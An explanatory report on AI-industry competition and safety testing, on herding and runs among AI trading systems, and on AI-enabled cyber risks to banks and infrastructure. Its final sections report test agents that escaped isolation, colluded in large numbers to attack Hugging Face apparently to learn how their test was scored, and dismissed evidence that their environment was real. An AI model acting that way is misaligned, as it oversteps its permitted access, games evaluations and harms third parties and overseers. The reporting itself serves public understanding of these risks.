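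In a third case, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and that the company described this as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Both sides agree that senior staff in different parts of the company now handle separate dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking. This arrangement may or may not be worse, but nobody gave competition with other AI developers as the reason for it.

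The same month, OpenAI slowed some of its training, which a simple race model would not predict. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold and began to rewrite its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, and it was worried that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the framework's "critical" level of hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

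OpenAI has since said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and has called for shared rules because a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). So competition did not stop OpenAI from slowing down, at least for a while. But it slowed down only after an embarrassing and very public accident, and a company might be less willing to accept that disadvantage for a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

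### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also make developers more careful, and calls this a "race to the top". A company that publishes a good safety technique lets others copy it. A company known for responsible behaviour also attracts good staff, and its rivals have to improve to keep theirs. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

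He does not deny that there is also a race to the bottom. He also admits that his strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Stronger efforts by Anthropic to pull its rivals towards better safety practices may therefore also speed up AI development.

The best evidence for his view is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within a few months of Anthropic's first one in 2023, as Anthropic points out. Some companies also began using automated filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. The timing is consistent with his view, but pressure from governments or a shared fear of scandal might have produced the same policies. Companies can also copy each other's exceptions. Anthropic's policy included one from the start in case rivals were careless, OpenAI later added its own, and a third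 developer could now cite both.

Caution can also be popular. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Axios. But an extra month of testing rarely gets the news coverage that the refusal did. Within hours of the refusal, OpenAI also announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with models for classified networks, so the Pentagon was not left short of AI.

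Moonshot, a Chinese developer, provides a clearer example of restraint that measurably reduced a model's abilities. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot had a particular reason to be careful because Kimi is an open-weight model. Anyone can download its trained parameters, so the company could not withdraw it if hackers used it.

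Even with this sacrifice, Kimi led the open-weight models on a general index of AI ability in early December, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The previous version had scored only 33% on the hacking test, and Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a potential 57.5-point gain, so a would-be attacker still got a much better tool than before. Moonshot's choice is evidence that a developer under heavy competition can exercise some caution, but it does not show that one would give up most of an improvement or delay a model for months.

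### Haste or ordinary error?

A harmful release does not prove that anyone hurried. Suppose a developer plans 60 days of tests, a rival launches an impressive model on day 35, and the developer releases its own on day 40. A month later, users discover a serious fault. Whether the early release is to blame depends on what would have happened in the remaining 20 days of testing.

If one of the cancelled tests would have caught the fault, the early release is to blame. If nobody had planned a test of that kind, the fault would have got through on day 60 as well, and the company made an ordinary mistake. If the company always stops testing at about day 40, whatever its rivals do, it may be impatient or overconfident, but the rival's launch did not cause the early release. New automated tests might also have covered in 40 days everything that used to take 60, in which case the company did not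 cut any testing.

An outsider could easily misread Anthropic's testing history. Its first policy required tests every three months. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, and then changed the interval to six months. An outsider would see a missed deadline followed by a weaker rule. According to Anthropic, the three extra days produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed ones. Its review also found real gaps, including tests that left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which could make a model look less capable than it is.

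The most useful evidence would be records made before a release: the original test plan, the list of known faults, and any message citing a rival's launch as the reason for changing the release date. Explanations given afterwards are less reliable. A company might blame its rivals for a decision it made to save money, and a company that did rush has a strong reason to deny it, particularly if it is being sued.

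With such records for many models, researchers could compare releases that closely followed a rival's launch with the same company's other releases. If competition causes haste, the first group should have more cancelled tests and more faults that those tests would have caught. But new techniques often reach several companies at about the same time, so launches may bunch together just when models have become more capable and harder to test. This would produce more faults even if nobody was rushing.

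Neither Anthropic's announcement of its new policy nor OpenAI's 2025 announcement includes a promise to publish how long tests were meant to take or which ones the company dropped. A regulator could ask developers to file their test plans before testing begins and explain any departure from them, much as Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions. This would be a small burden for a careful developer.

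## How could hurried use of AI in trading and lending destabilise markets?

Hurried use of AI could destabilise markets if many financial firms let similar systems buy, sell or lend before anyone had seen how those systems behave together in a crisis. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, ranks eleven features of AI that can worsen old weaknesses in finance, such as heavy borrowing. It puts the difficulty of monitoring AI first, followed by dependence on a few suppliers and the similarity of models, with speed fifth. *Good AI, bad for banks?* (Kerbl, 2025) reviews warnings from five institutions, including the International Monetary Fund, and finds herding among the four risks they named most often.

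Much of this has yet to happen. Trading programs based on machine learning already account for 60–70% of share trading volume in the United States and other large markets, according to *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026). But most of these programs do one narrow job. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference of central bankers in June that trading firms mostly use more autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (*Agents of change*, 2026).

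### Ten funds and one model

Suppose ten funds each have a 5% chance of selling $1 billion of shares on any given day. The table compares funds that decide independently with funds that all follow the same model.

| | Independent decisions | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| **Average sales per day** | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| **Chance that nobody sells** | 60% | 95% |
| **Chance that three or more sell** | 1.2% | 5% |
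| **Chance that all ten sell** | about 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 20 |

Average sales are the same, but the shared model leads to a $10 billion sale about once a month. It makes the market look calmer on most days, so a supervisor who studied only two quiet weeks might prefer it.

Real funds would fall in between. Suppose a shared signal to sell arrives on 6.25% of days, and each fund acts on it 80% of the time because its managers sometimes overrule the model. Each fund still sells on 5% of days, but all ten sell together on about one day in 150, or more than once a year. Occasional human judgement therefore helps, but far less than independent decisions would.

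Similar models can also lead funds to buy the same assets in good times, so that one piece of bad news hurts all the funds. Hurry may make the funds' models more similar, because the quickest way to catch up with a rival that uses AI is to buy the model it uses.

### When selling causes more selling

A market can absorb a large sale if there are willing buyers, but the sale is more dangerous when the fall in price forces other investors to sell too. Suppose a group of funds owns $10 billion of bonds, bought with $2 billion of their own money and $8 billion of loans, and their lenders don't let them hold bonds worth more than five times their own money. If bond prices fall by 5%, the funds have $9.5 billion of bonds and only $1.5 billion of their own money left. Their limit is now $7.5 billion, so they have to sell $2 billion of bonds, about a fifth of the total.

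The size of the next round of forced sales depends on how many buyers there are. If every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%, the remaining bonds lose another 2%, the funds have to sell a further $0.6 billion, and the selling soon dies out. If every $1 billion lowers the price by 4%, the second round comes to $2.4 billion, more than the first, and leaves the funds with less than half of what they started with.

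Spirals like this are older than modern AI. In the 1980s many American investors followed a computerised strategy called portfolio insurance, which meant selling more as prices fell. It contributed to the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost 22.6% in a day. AI could make such a spiral worse by removing buyers, if the systems that might have bought respond to the fall by selling. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this kind of danger, in which AI systems that react quickly and learn from the same data make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt.

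### The Flash Crash

The best-known case of automated selling is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2.32 that afternoon, with investors already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Their value depended on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company had set its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began to resell them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose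 by only about 200. The reselling raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although there were hardly any new buyers.

The contracts lost more than 5% in under five minutes. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in them for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. In the market for individual shares, where many automated traders had withdrawn, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices over 60% away from where they had been moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to sensible levels by 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled the trades with the most absurd prices.

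The Flash Crash did not involve a hurried deployment, since nobody had just released a new system. The fund company had sold just as many contracts once before, but it had worked partly by hand, with programs that also took account of price and time, and the sale had taken more than five hours. On 6 May it took about 20 minutes. The fund's program may not fully explain the crash, because a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later admitted to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on that day. The crash is good evidence that programs can drive a market down before people understand what is happening, and also evidence that such a market can recover quickly.

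### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest share traders in the United States, is a closer example of hurried deployment. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new programme for small investors' orders, less than a month after the SEC had approved it. Knight wrote new software to take part from the first day. In its 2013 order against the company, the SEC described what went wrong.

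A technician installed the new software on seven of Knight's eight servers and forgot the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched this function on. When customers' orders arrived, the eighth server began to buy and sell without counting how much it had already traded. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which made those servers do the same thing.

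In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies. For 37 of these companies, the share price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight lost more than $460 million, and other investors had to rescue it within days. But it bore most of the loss itself, and there was no wider crash.

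Judging by the SEC's findings, Knight's failure looks more like an ordinary mistake than a hasty one. The company had no written procedure for a second technician to review an installation, and staff failed to act on 97 automatic emails, sent before the market opened, that mentioned the error. Knight was working to a tight deadline and would have lost business to rivals by joining late, but the SEC did not find that it had dropped a check in order to be ready.

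People had written the instructions in both cases, so investigators could read them and find the fault. They could not do the same with a large trained model. AI may also make failures like Knight's more common. Tobias Adrian, a senior IMF official, points out that AI makes it quicker to write and test trading strategies (Adrian 2026, in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*). Firms can therefore start using a strategy sooner, though they can also withdraw it sooner if it fails.

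### Runs by machines

A fund can suffer a run, as a bank can. Anand and colleagues tested whether AI investors would start one. Their longer paper, *Ex Machina*, describes an imaginary fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom may withdraw early.

An investor who leaves gets 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell investments worth 1.25, because it gets a poor price for a quick sale, and the investors who stay bear the loss. They share whatever is left, multiplied by 2*θ*, where *θ* is a number up to 1 that stands for the strength of the economy. When *θ* is 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.2 if nobody leaves, 1 if 20 others leave and about 0.79 if 29 others leave, so staying makes sense only if fewer than 20 others are likely to leave. Whatever the others do, an investor does better by leaving when *θ* is below 0.5 and by staying when it is above 0.77.

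The researchers gave the 30 places first to Q-learning algorithms, simple programs that learn by trial and error, and then to 30 copies of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the basic version, the Q-learners all left when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed above it. The copies of R1 made the right choice when the economy was clearly weak or clearly strong, but disagreed when it was in between.

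The researchers then added the possibility of default. The fund now doubled its remaining money with probability *θ* and otherwise lost all of it. The average return was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should not change their behaviour. The language models hardly changed theirs, but the Q-learners learned to leave the fund at almost every value of *θ*, even when the economy was strong and leaving made them all poorer.

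This happens because a Q-learner stops gathering information about an option that has gone badly. It keeps an estimate of what staying is worth, and after each attempt it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. Suppose *θ* is 0.8, everybody stays and the estimate is at its correct value of 1.6. Five defaults in a row would lower it to 0.94, less than the 1 from leaving. The Q-learner then leaves, so it gets no more evidence that staying usually pays 2. The chance that any five attempts all end in default is only about 1 in 3,000, but training lasted for 500,000 rounds. Random experiments could have corrected the mistake, but the algorithm made fewer of them as training went on. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold stoves too.

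Longer training made the Q-learners more likely to run, so haste did not cause this fault. But a simulation revealed it, and a firm in a hurry might skip that kind of test.

The language models were safer but harder to predict. All 30 copies received identical instructions, and the researchers had set the model's randomness to the minimum. Yet at middle values of *θ*, some copies expected the rest to stay, while others left as a precaution. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*, they all adopted the same kind of rule, leaving if the estimate fell below a threshold. Slightly different estimates also stopped the Q-learners from all leaving together, at least when there was no risk of default.

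Copies of one model will not always act alike, which complicates the example of the ten funds. The language models agreed when the facts clearly favoured one choice and disagreed when the best choice depended on what the others did. That is somewhat reassuring for a supervisor, but it would still be hard to predict whether worrying news would cause a few withdrawals or a great many. The experiment also leaves out much of what happens in a real bank run. Each language model chose once, without seeing what the others did, whereas bank customers watch the queue get longer. Q-learning is much simpler than the best trading software.

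### Lenders and their suppliers

Trouble in lending would build up more slowly. Suppose a bank's new AI model approves businesses that other banks turn down. In good years nearly all of them repay, so the model appears accurate and rival banks install something similar. But the models all wrongly rate some borrowers as safe, and in the next recession those borrowers default together. The models then all reject more applicants at the same time, and even sound businesses cannot renew their loans.

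Adrian expects lending decisions to become more automated, and thinks the real test will come when defaults rise and credit is short. A few more months of testing would not show how a model performs in a recession, because testers cannot create one. Banks can try their models on records of earlier recessions, but Cecchetti and colleagues warn that AI learns from past data and performs poorly in rare events absent from that data. A regulator might do better to limit how much a bank can lend using an untried model than to delay the model.

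Weistroffer (2026), in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*, finds that firms that use AI for different tasks can still depend on the same supplier. The European Central Bank (ECB) published the paper in November, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Suppose one bank uses a supplier's model to assess borrowers, another uses it to catch fraud and an asset manager uses it for research. An outage at the supplier would disrupt all three. The second bank would have to either let payments through unchecked or block them, and blocking them could leave its customers unable to pay their bills.

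A supplier could also release an update that changes how its model judges risk. Hundreds of firms might then start to behave differently on the same morning, and this would be less obvious than an outage. Such updates are the most direct link between the race among AI developers and financial stability. If a developer cuts its tests short because a rival has just launched a model, the under-tested update reaches even careful banks.

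Suppliers can also withhold a model. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* reports that British banks had only restricted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, which the government's AI adviser called a wake-up call. Using a second supplier gives a bank some protection, but less if both rent computers from the same cloud company.

In the ECB's *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned of herding and of suppliers that are too big to fail if AI came into wide use and a few companies supplied it. Raconteur cites a Cambridge survey in which 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) now treats heavy reliance on a small cluster of providers as a fact. Nobody seems to know how many firms use each model, or for what purpose. Weistroffer's paper calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight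 of the most important suppliers.

### Overpriced AI shares

A crash in the shares of AI companies is a separate risk, and it could happen even if no bank or fund used AI. The ECB warns that current prices depend on very ambitious profit forecasts, that AI companies are taking on more debt, and that they finance one another in ways that make real demand hard to judge. In June, Adrian was less worried about share prices. He said that American shares looked less stretched than they had earlier in the year, and that this did not look like a classic bubble because profits had kept beating expectations. He was more concerned that the largest technology companies borrow about half of what they invest in AI, and that their chips may be out of date before they have repaid the loans. In August, ECB economists argued that a sharp fall was increasingly likely whether or not investors were being rational,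 as Wealth Professional's *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (2026) reports. The two risks could combine, since a sudden fall in AI shares might make similar trading systems sell together.

### People panic too

One objection is that markets crashed long before computers existed, and that people are at least as prone to herding as machines. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California used phones and banking apps to withdraw $42 billion themselves, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Fund managers also have a selfish reason to follow the crowd, because they are less likely to be fired for losing money when everybody else does too. The language models in the experiment, by contrast, never abandoned a healthy fund.

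AI systems that trade in different ways might make markets steadier. If some buy what others are selling, a fall in price stops sooner. A system that reads a thousand company reports overnight may also find bargains that frightened investors miss.

This reply works against anyone who compares AI with an imaginary market of calm, independent humans. But it depends on the systems being varied, and nobody is responsible for keeping them varied. A fund that switches to the most popular model gets better forecasts, while most of the extra danger it creates falls on others. People are also slower, which gives the authorities time to act. A crisis that lasts four minutes would leave little time for a meeting like the one in 1998, when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the main creditors of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund close to collapse, and 14 firms put in about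 $3.6 billion over the following days.

There is little evidence so far on whether AI would herd more than the people it replaces. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulations to find out which features of AI agents lead to herding. A committee of British MPs had accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach, which it denied, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

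### Circuit breakers for AI agents

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, the market shuts for the day. The old thresholds started at 10%, which the Flash Crash did not reach, so regulators lowered them afterwards and added limits on the price swings of individual shares. The market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A pause gives investors time to check whether bad news is true and buyers time to find the money.

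But a badly designed circuit breaker can cause the panic it is meant to stop. On 4 January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% move and closed the market for the day at 7%. It shut the market on its first day and again three days later, after less than half an hour of trading. Investors had apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities suspended the rule that week.

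Anand et al. and Cecchetti et al. both recommend circuit breakers as part of the response to AI. These work best on an exchange, where one operator can halt all trading. Adrian's main worry about speed is that automated trading will spread from busy exchanges to quieter markets, such as private markets and those where dealers trade directly with one another. These markets have fewer buyers, so a given sale lowers the price further, and they may have no central operator who can halt trading.

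Breeden asks whether AI agents need their own safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She also asks whether the agents' objectives could include the public interest. She thinks it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does.

An ordinary circuit breaker stops all trading in a share. A switch for a single faulty model would let everybody else carry on, but the authorities would first have to know which orders came from that model. If the model were popular, switching it off would remove many buyers as well as sellers. It would also leave trades half finished. When Knight stopped, it was holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Somebody would need a plan for clearing up positions like these,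 possibly at dozens of firms at once. A switch in London would also not stop a copy of the same model from selling the same bonds in New York or Singapore.

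## How could AI hacking ability disrupt finance and infrastructure?

AI hacking ability could disrupt banks, hospitals and water supplies if attackers get a powerful model before the owners of vulnerable software fix it. On 15 May 2026, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury warned that frontier models could already hack better, faster and more cheaply than a skilled human, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said the timeline for AI-powered attacks "is not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

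### The race between attack and repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend, such as read other people's files. An exploit is a tool that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch fixes it. Researchers who find a vulnerability usually tell the software's maker privately and give it 90 days to publish a patch. Each organisation that uses the software then has to test and install the patch.

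Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. This puts organisations that have not yet installed the patch in more danger than before. They used to have some time to install it, because human experts needed days or weeks to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. The European Systemic Risk Board (2026) wrote in a formal warning in June that frontier models can do this in minutes or hours.

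Many organisations failed to install security patches in time even under the old timetable. In March 2017, Microsoft published a patch for a serious Windows flaw. Almost two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

Suppose a bank receives 15 patches a week and has enough staff to test and install 20. Each patch takes a week, and attackers need two weeks to build an exploit, so the bank finishes first. If attackers need only a day, every flaw leaves the bank exposed for six days. Now suppose AI finds so many flaws that 40 patches arrive each week. The queue grows by 20 a week, and after ten weeks a new patch has 200 others in front of it. The bank will take 11 weeks to install it, and attackers will have an exploit for all but the first day of that time.

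The bank can install the most urgent patches first, but this works only while no more than 20 a week are urgent. Beyond that, the European Systemic Risk Board warns, a bank may have to choose between leaving serious holes open and testing patches less thoroughly. Suppose halving the tests lets the bank install all 40 patches, but raises the chance that a patch causes an outage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The bank would then have an outage about every five weeks instead of about once a year.

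A faulty software update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. The damage was so widespread because so many organisations ran the same software, which is also why one exploit can work against thousands of victims.

The European Systemic Risk Board expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first. Defenders can use a model to write patches and check new software before anyone uses it, but the Board expects these benefits to arrive gradually over the next few years. Attackers need only one exploit that works, and a failed attempt that crashes the victim's computer hardly matters to them. A bank has to keep payments running while it installs patches, and every patch has to work. Patching may be even harder for a water company,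 because some of its equipment is decades old and cannot easily be switched off.

### From lost records to withdrawals

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created after the 2008 crisis to watch for financial risks that cross borders. In a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August 2026, he named cyberattacks as the most immediate concern raised by frontier AI (Financial Stability Board, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models*, 2026). Bailey asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in Martin, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern' to global financial system*, 2026).

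Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of the most serious dangers to the country, includes a scenario for one such attack. In an earlier edition, summarised in the Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, a hostile state or a criminal group attacks one of the networks through which financial firms make payments or complete trades. The attacker overwrites the data on the network's hard drives and disables a backup. The network stops completely for at least a week and works only partly for another few weeks. Recovery could take months, with a strong possibility that some data would be lost permanently. Martin reports that in the 2026 edition, restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trust their account balances could withdraw enough money to threaten the whole financial system.

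Lost data might lead to withdrawals. Suppose a bank's last clean copy of its accounts is three days old, and a customer who had £4,000 when it was made has since received £2,000 in wages and spent £500. The bank has to reconstruct these transactions from the records of employers, shops and other banks, some of which may be damaged too, and do the same for millions of customers. Until it finishes, it doesn't know how much it can safely pay each of them. Customers of other banks hear the news and take out cash in case theirs is next.

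The usual remedies for a bank run would be less effective if an attack had damaged the bank's records. A central bank can lend to a bank that has run short of money, but a loan does not restore the records. Deposit insurance covers savers when a bank fails, but the insurer needs the records to know how much to pay each saver.

Other banks might also hoard their money because they could not tell whether a payment to the damaged bank would come back. Before frontier models existed, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that an attack on one of the five biggest American banks would affect more than a third of the network's assets, and that hoarding could block payments worth more than 2.5 times daily GDP, Finextra reports. Investment funds that could not move money would then miss repayments to their lenders. In his letter, Bailey also expresses concern about heavy borrowing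 and high prices for AI shares, and warns that a large shock could trigger several weaknesses at once, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

An attack that destroys a bank's records beyond recovery is a worst case, and it does not require AI. A criminal who wants money has little reason to attempt it, and a state that trades through the same networks would hurt itself. AI would mainly increase the number of groups able to carry out such an attack.

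A good backup would also stop the scenario early. Bailey wants firms to be able to restore their most important systems "from bare metal", meaning on empty computers, using a clean copy of the data. If firms keep that copy where attackers cannot reach it, the customer with £4,000 might wait a few days instead of months. UK Finance reports that the Bank of England is considering exercises that simulate attacks on several firms at once, with little time to respond. The European Central Bank told the largest banks it supervises to produce plans for AI-driven attacks by 31 October.

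### Have the attacks begun?

By 1 September 2026, companies such as Microsoft were issuing noticeably more patches, but there had been no sign of widespread attacks on the newly disclosed flaws, according to Martin. The lack of any such sign is awkward for those who gave the most urgent warnings. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that five days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies had said in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare.

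Some of the companies that signed sell AI models or security products, so they gain if customers are worried. Financial regulators, which do not have that motive, gave much the same warning. According to the UK government, 82% of the British banks, insurers and asset managers that the Bank of England surveyed in the first half of 2026 listed cyberattacks among the five greatest risks to the financial system, up ten percentage points from 2024.

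The calm has at least three possible explanations. Criminals may not yet have had access to the best hacking models, in which case the calm could end when they get them. They may have been making enough money from stolen passwords and other old methods, in which case the warnings exaggerated the danger. Or spies may already have used the flaws without anyone noticing. A larger number of patches fits all three explanations, because it shows that people are finding more flaws but not whether attackers are using them.

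### Claude Mythos and staged release

The first explanation depends on decisions like the one Anthropic made in April 2026, when it disclosed that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of this ability. According to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model could find and exploit such flaws on its own. Anthropic gave selected organisations access first. In a staged release like this, a developer gives a model to chosen users, such as people who defend computer networks, and to everyone else later or never.

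Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws on its first day. Software makers publish 100 patches a week, and their customers take four weeks to install each one. The table shows how far the repairs have got when attackers obtain an equally good model.

| Defenders' head start | Patched everywhere | Patch published but not installed everywhere | No patch yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 weeks** | 0 | 400 | 600 |
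| **8 weeks** | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| **14 weeks** | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

A head start of four weeks achieves almost nothing and may do harm, because attackers can use the 400 published patches to find flaws. Almost all the benefit comes in the next ten weeks. If AI helped the makers publish all 1,000 patches in the first week, everyone would still need until the fifth week to install them. The last row is too optimistic, because some devices never get a patch and new software brings new flaws.

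The developer only partly controls the length of the head start. If it plans to wait 14 weeks but a rival publicly releases a similar model after eight, attackers have 600 flaws to choose from. The European Systemic Risk Board expects attackers to get comparable models eventually, through theft, leaks, their own research or open release. Competition among AI developers can therefore endanger banks even if every bank is cautious in its own use of AI.

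A staged release also leaves people out, including the British banks that had only restricted access to Mythos. The leading developers are all outside the European Union, and the European Systemic Risk Board called for measures to give its members timely access to new models. Even financial regulators had to ask for information. National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats* reports that in May Anthropic agreed to brief the members of the Financial Stability Board about Mythos after Bailey requested a briefing.

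Organisations left out of a staged release can endanger those included. Suppose ten banks share a payment network, and an attacker who breaks into any one of them can disrupt the network. Suppose also that a bank's chance of a serious break-in each year is 1% if it has used the model to find its security flaws, and 5% if it hasn't. If all ten have used it, the chance of at least one break-in during the year is about 10%. If four haven't, it is about 23%. But giving more organisations access also gives thieves more places to steal the model from, and a developer can widen the group only so far before the release is no longer really staged.

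OpenAI chose a different arrangement for Astra, the model whose development it had partly paused in August. On 1 September it announced that it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This lets a company sell most of a model while holding back the most dangerous part. Unlike denying people access to the model altogether, it depends on restrictions that users cannot get around.

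Both decisions count against the simple claim that competition makes developers reckless, because each company gave up some sales, at least temporarily, while preparing to sell shares to the public. But investors may also like a company that looks responsible and has a model too powerful to release. Bailey does not want to rely on developers' own choices. In his letter, he complained that many countries lack safeguards for the release of advanced models, and he called on governments to close the gaps together.

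### Test agents that attacked real companies

Between July and September 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. The best known case is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

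Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic also partly blamed the models, which had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

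The public learned about several of these incidents because the developers reported them (Muncaster, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). A developer that expects a scandal or a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet, so other incidents may have gone unreported.

It is hard to say whether haste was a cause. Checking whether a test computer can reach the internet should take hours, so Anthropic would not have needed months of extra time to prevent its four incidents. In August, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but a slow reaction is not evidence of a rushed test. But so many similar failures within a few months suggest that developers' precautions had not kept up with what their models could do. Competition may have been one reason, and another may be that the models'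 new abilities surprised everybody.

Martin's list of evaluations that went wrong also includes one at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute doesn't compete for customers, so commercial competition cannot be the whole explanation. Better evidence may come from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, which alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers could request internal messages that show whether anyone skipped a check to save time.

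These incidents also complicate the case for longer testing before release. To find out how well a model can hack, testers have to let it try, and every extra test is another opportunity for it to escape the test environment. Delaying a release makes outsiders safer only if testers use the time to build secure test environments.

### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages private and proves who sent them. Many methods rely on calculations that are easy to do and hard to undo. For example, multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 takes a few seconds, but working out the two numbers from 3,233 takes much longer. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, typically uses numbers of more than 600 digits. Anyone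 who found a quick way to undo the calculation could read the messages it protects.

The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Patching one program cannot remove them, so organisations have to replace the method on both a bank's servers and its customers' phones. The US standards agency NIST has already adopted replacements, called post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect these standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

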